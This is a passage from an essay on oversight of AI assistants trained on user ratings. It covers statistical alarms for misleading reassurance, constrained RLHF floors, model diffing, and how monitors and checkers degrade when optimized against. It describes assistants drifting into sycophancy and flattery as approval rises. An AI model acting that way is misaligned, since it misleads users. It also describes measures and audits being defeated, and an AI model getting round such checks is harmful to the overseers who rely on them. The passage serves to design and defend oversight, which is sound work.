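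| Being able to manage alone | A full solution may please people more than a hint | The same people ask the same kind of question more often | Volunteers solve problems each month without the assistant |
| Sleep and time with other people | People rate answers, not evenings | More long conversations after midnight | A fixed panel, including people who have quit, answers a monthly question |
| Fairness to absent people | They have no rating button | More requests for help in a dispute with a named person | Experts check whether the advice considered the other side |

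Traces are easy to collect and appear early, but they are ambiguous. More conversations after midnight may just mean that the assistant has become popular with night-shift workers. A trace such as a run of unexplained corrections should therefore trigger only more measurement, like a larger sample for the held-out measure. Only the held-out measures should be able to stop anything automatically.

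### Setting the alarm

Suppose experts code 400 random conversations a week for misleading reassurance and normally find it in 10% of them. The standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. If the developers set the alarm three standard errors above normal, it goes off at 14.5%, which is 58 conversations out of 400.

| True rate of misleading reassurance | Chance of an alarm in any one week |
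|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.13% |
| 12% | 6% |
| 14% | 39% |
| 16% | 79% |
| 18% | 97% |

With no real change, this measure gives a false alarm about every 365 weeks by exact calculation. Ten independent measures with the same rule together give one about every 37 weeks. The normal approximation roughly doubles these intervals, to about 740 and 74 weeks.

The rule catches large jumps well but often misses small ones for weeks. It would take 16 weeks on average to detect a lasting rise to 12%, whereas a CUSUM chart would take about six, so the developers should run both. During training, a model can change a great deal in a few days, so the experts should code a sample each time the model has moved a fixed distance from its starting point, whatever the date.

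If each conversation takes five minutes to read, 400 of them take about 33 hours, or most of one expert's working week. That is a small amount of work for a large company, even with ten measures.

### What an alarm stops

Since ten measures will give a false alarm every year or so, the first alarm should have a mild consequence. The developers could pause any increase in training on ratings for a week while the experts code a second sample of 400. If the rate in the second sample is above 13%, two standard errors over the baseline, the developers would stop training on ratings, launch no new version, and return users to the last version that passed.

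The second sample only slightly reduces the chance of detecting a real change. If the true rate is 16%, the second sample's rate exceeds 13% about 95% of the time, so the chance of a confirmed alarm in any one week falls from 79% to 75%. If nothing has changed, the second sample's rate exceeds 13% only 2.3% of the time, and ten measures would then cause a needless stop about once in 60 years.

A confirmed alarm means that misleading reassurance has become more common, but not necessarily that honesty has become the binding constraint, because the better ratings might justify the increase. To find out, the developers can compare how much misleading reassurance rises per point of approval across successive versions. Suppose that early in training, approval rose by two points while misleading reassurance rose by half a point, and that later, approval rose by half a point while misleading reassurance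 rose by two. The increase in misleading reassurance per point of approval has grown from a quarter of a point to four points. Somebody still has to judge whether the added approval justifies that increase, but a sixteenfold rise is a good reason to ask. This estimate needs much more data than the alarm does. Reliably distinguishing a 10% rate from a 12% rate takes about 3,800 conversations from each version.

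### Floors for values with a measure

Developers can also protect a value during training if they can measure it automatically. In constrained reward training, they set a floor for each such value, and the training adjusts the weight on that value to keep it from falling below the floor.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained a small language model to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its replies matched the wording of a real reply, and another measured whether they had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, the average of several metrics not used in training rose and then fell. The researchers set targets for the two rewards at the values where this average peaked, and trained the model to reach them while otherwise staying close to its starting point.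 This worked better than a fixed weighting of the two rewards, and targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar method to harm. Raters judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and training maximized helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses to test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. None of the seven fixed weightings of helpfulness against harm that they tried did as well. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit.

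The adjustable weight is a Lagrange multiplier. In its simplest form, the rule for updating it after each batch of answers is

new λ = max(0, old λ + η(b − g))

where g is the measured level of the value, b is its floor and η sets the size of the step. The multiplier rises while the value is below its floor and falls while it is above. (For a limit such as the one on harm, the signs of b and g are reversed.) Here is an invented example with two floors and η = 0.01 per percentage point:

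| Update | Accuracy (floor 90%) | Accuracy's multiplier | Clarity (floor 80%) | Clarity's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.01 | 86% | 0 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.04 | 86% | 0 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.06 | 87% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.06 | 86% | 0 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.06 | 86% | 0 |

Accuracy has settled at its floor and that floor's multiplier is positive, so the accuracy floor binds, while the clarity floor doesn't. At the optimum, the multiplier is the shadow price, a result that *CLAUSE* (2025) applies to a language-model agent with limits on its steps and tokens. In the example, lowering the accuracy floor by one percentage point would raise the average rating by about 0.06 points.

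Real multipliers can behave this way. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a coding model with a limit on the average number of clarifying questions it could ask per task. The multiplier stayed positive with a limit of 0.5 or 0.75 questions, was positive only some of the time with a limit of one, and was close to zero with higher limits. The model's test results fit this pattern. Its code passed about 70% of tests with a limit of 0.5, 75% with 0.75, and 77% with one, and higher limits brought no further improvement. A second multiplier, for the number of turns in a conversation, was zero at every update because the model never came near that limit.

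Rajput and Vogelstein warn that small batches made their updates noisy. Moskovitz and colleagues found that multipliers could stay high for too long after the model had met its targets. They also note that the standard theory guarantees only that the multipliers' average settles, not their final values. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that gap. For now, developers should look at a multiplier's average over many updates.

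With several floors, one multiplier can distort the effect of the others. A common training method called GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their scores by the spread of those scores. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that if developers combine the reward and the penalties before dividing, raising one multiplier changes the spread, which changes the effective weight of everything else. The paper's method instead divides each part by its own spread before combining them, which made the floors easier to enforce. But its multipliers are no longer exact shadow prices. The multipliers and the reward's weight must also add up to one, so a multiplier can fall merely because another has risen.

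A multiplier that keeps rising while its floor stays the same is a useful warning, because it means that protecting the value requires giving up more and more approval. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead, which leaves developers with no multiplier to watch. But the multiplier doesn't measure what the value is worth to users, and it can't detect pressure on a value that nobody measures.

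Floors can speed up the loss of an unmeasured value. Suppose the owners of the four-value feed set a floor of 5 for diversity but don't measure well-being. Once diversity falls to 5, further gains in revenue and quality reduce only well-being. When revenue and quality reach 6 each, well-being is down to 1.7, compared with 3.7 without the floor, and welfare is 18.7 instead of 19.5. The floor helps if optimization continues to the limit, where welfare is 17.2 with the floor and 14.1 without it.

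### Looking for values that nobody listed

The experts who code 400 conversations a week can also look for problems that aren't on the list. Before coding each conversation, they should write down anything in it that they would object to, because coding first would make them more likely to notice only the problems on the list. A problem in 1% of conversations has a 98% chance of appearing in a week's sample. A problem in 0.1% has a 33% chance of appearing in one week and a 96% chance over eight weeks. Somebody has to keep the notes and look for repeats, because one strange conversation is easy to dismiss.

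Comparing the old and new models directly is more sensitive to changes. The developers give both models the same prompts and ask people who don't know which model is which, or what to look for, to describe how the answers differ. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated a similar process:

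1. Group related prompts and collect answers from both models.
2. Have a language model read about 20 pairs of answers from one group and propose a difference.
3. Have another language model use that description to tell the two models' answers apart on new prompts, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Keep only the differences that pass a statistical test, with a correction for the number of tests.

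The researchers secretly gave one of two identical models a persona, and repeated this for 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, although only about 65% of the unrelated prompt groups revealed it. Developers who used just a few kinds of prompt could easily have missed some of the personas.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared two versions of a Gemini model and found changes that Google hadn't documented. For example, the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. But the paper's methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user was female, because the model never expressed that assumption in its answers to the test prompts. Developers who can see inside both models can also compare their internal features, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does as a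 first step towards finding "unknown unknowns".

These methods find differences, but people still have to decide which ones matter. More tables in the assistant's responses are probably harmless, but a drop in how often it asks about someone's circumstances might be the first sign of a neglected value. A doctor or teacher may recognize that sign sooner than an engineer would.

A comparison with the old model can still come too late if training has already gone too far. Developers can look ahead by making a small trial increase in optimization pressure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that for a small increase β,

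change in a behaviour ≈ β × covariance(behaviour, reward)

among the current model's answers to a prompt. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between answers with it and answers without it, where p is how common the behaviour is. If 10% of answers contain misleading reassurance and they score half a point higher on average, then β = 0.2 adds about 0.9 percentage points. For a listed value, developers can therefore predict the direction of a small change before they train anything.

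Developers can't calculate this for a value nobody has thought of, but they can still run the trial and compare the results blind. Best-of-n selection makes this easy, since they can compare the answers it picks with the current model's ordinary answers without training anything.

They should try several values of n, because a small trial can miss what happens at the very top of the reward scale. The next table covers two imaginary reward models. In both, 10% of ordinary answers contain misleading reassurance. The first model spreads these misleading answers evenly over the top 80% of scores. The second puts a fifth of them in the top 4% and spreads the rest over the whole scale.

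| Answers per prompt | Misleading reassurance, first reward model | Misleading reassurance, second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 16% |
| 16 | 12% | 32% |

With two answers per prompt, the reward models look the same. With 16, the second is clearly dangerous.

Some losses would go undetected even with all of these methods. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that a company could detect by adding a monitor from failures that no available signal would reveal. Of 36 publicly documented failures of deployed systems, 53% had triggered no alarm. Open-ended searches can find the first kind, but a harm that appears only in users' lives, such as a neglected friendship, may leave no trace in the conversations. Only the panel could report such a harm, provided its monthly question was broad enough to include it.

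### When the warning becomes a target

The most serious objection to this design is that developers can prevent alarms without fixing the underlying problem. If experts count misleading reassurances and a high count stops a launch, developers will look for ways to lower the count. Some of these will make the assistant more honest, but others will just add a cautious sentence that the experts accept as honesty.

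A team can unintentionally defeat the alarm by retesting until a version passes. Suppose a new version's true rate is 16%, which gives it a 21% chance of passing a single weekly test. If the team keeps making changes that have no real effect and retests after each one, its chance of passing at least once is 50% after three tests and 90% after ten. Limiting how often the team can test prevents most of this problem. The measuring team could allow one retest per launch and report only whether the version passed, since withholding the exact result also gives developers less information to tune against.

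Limits don't help if training uses the measure. The simplest protection is to keep some measures out of training, including both the data and the question used to code it. If the company trains on 300 of the 400 coded conversations each week and keeps 100 for the alarm, the standard error doubles to 3 points and the alarm threshold rises to 19%. The chance of catching a rise to 16% in a given week then drops from 79% to 21%. The remaining 100 are also less independent than they look, because the assistant is learning to satisfy the same experts and their definition of misleading reassurance.

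Rotating the measures, much as a state could rotate audit items, makes any one of them harder to learn. But each new measure needs a baseline, so the old and new ones have to overlap. After 12 weeks, the standard error of a new baseline is about 0.4 points, which is precise enough for an alarm set 4.5 points higher. There seems to be little direct evidence of how well rotation or limits on consultation work in AI training. Both are reasonable precautions, but they may not work against a strong optimizer.

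Responding to a measure can also damage it in a less obvious way. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied automatic checkers for tasks with two requirements, such as a maths answer that must be both correct and in the right format. Suppose a company audits its format checker by how well the checker separates successful answers from failures. As the model masters the format, nearly all the remaining failures are wrong answers in perfect format, which a format checker can't detect. Even a perfect format checker then ranks a success above a failure with probability

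1 − q/2

where q is the share of failures that have the right format. In one experiment, a perfect checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, though nothing was wrong with it.

If the company responds by retraining the checker on the model's recent answers, the checker can get worse, because those answers contain hardly any format errors to learn from. Cieślak and Łubiński found that keeping old failures in the data prevented this. A company with an automatic checker for flattery should keep the answers from its most flattering models and test the checker on them indefinitely. Otherwise, after a few years of well-behaved models, the checker may no longer recognize flattery when it returns. The same applies to detectors that examine a model's internals or compare several reward models.

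Protecting the measure means the assistant can't learn from the experts' judgements. If training on them could cut misleading reassurance from 10% to 5% of conversations, an assistant with a million conversations a day would mislead people in 50,000 fewer of them. Refusing to use the judgements just to protect the measure would be hard to defend. But a company that trains on everything it knows has no independent way to notice when the training stops working.

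A reasonable compromise is to train on most of the information but hold out at least one measure of each value that works differently from those used in training. For honesty, the company could train on the experts' codes and, instead of using the weekly count, phone a few hundred users a month later to ask whether the advice turned out to be right. When a held-out measure reveals a serious problem, the developers can train on it too, but it then stops being an independent check, so they first need a replacement that already has a baseline.

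### Who chooses the values, and who can stop a launch

Developers who write the list of values to monitor alone may overlook those that nobody on their team cares about. People who have stopped using the assistant, and people who deal with its effects, such as teachers and therapists, should be able to add to the list. Adding a value should be easier than removing one, but there should still be some barrier to adding values, because 20 measures produce twice as many false alarms as ten.

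Some entries on the list will be controversial. A lonely person who talks to the assistant until two in the morning may be better off for it, and may resent a company that treats those hours as harm. Publishing the list would at least let users object to it. It would also give developers a better idea of what to optimize for, so the company could publish the values but keep the exact measures private.

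People whose goals include raising ratings or daily use shouldn't have the authority to lift an alarm. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, but didn't say in its announcement who could refuse approval. It also promised to act on qualitative doubts, which is hard to turn into a rule because such doubts have no threshold.

A company can set a warning threshold based on how many testers object. Suppose ten people try each new version of an assistant, and any two of them can delay the launch by two weeks. If each tester objects to a good version 5% of the time, they will delay about 9% of good versions. If a version has a real fault that each tester notices 40% of the time, they will delay it about 95% of the time. Letting a single tester cause a delay would hold up 40% of good versions, which few companies would tolerate for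 long. These figures assume that testers judge independently, so they should write down their verdicts before discussing them. They also shouldn't have to explain what is wrong, because they may not be able to if the assistant is neglecting a value that nobody has named.
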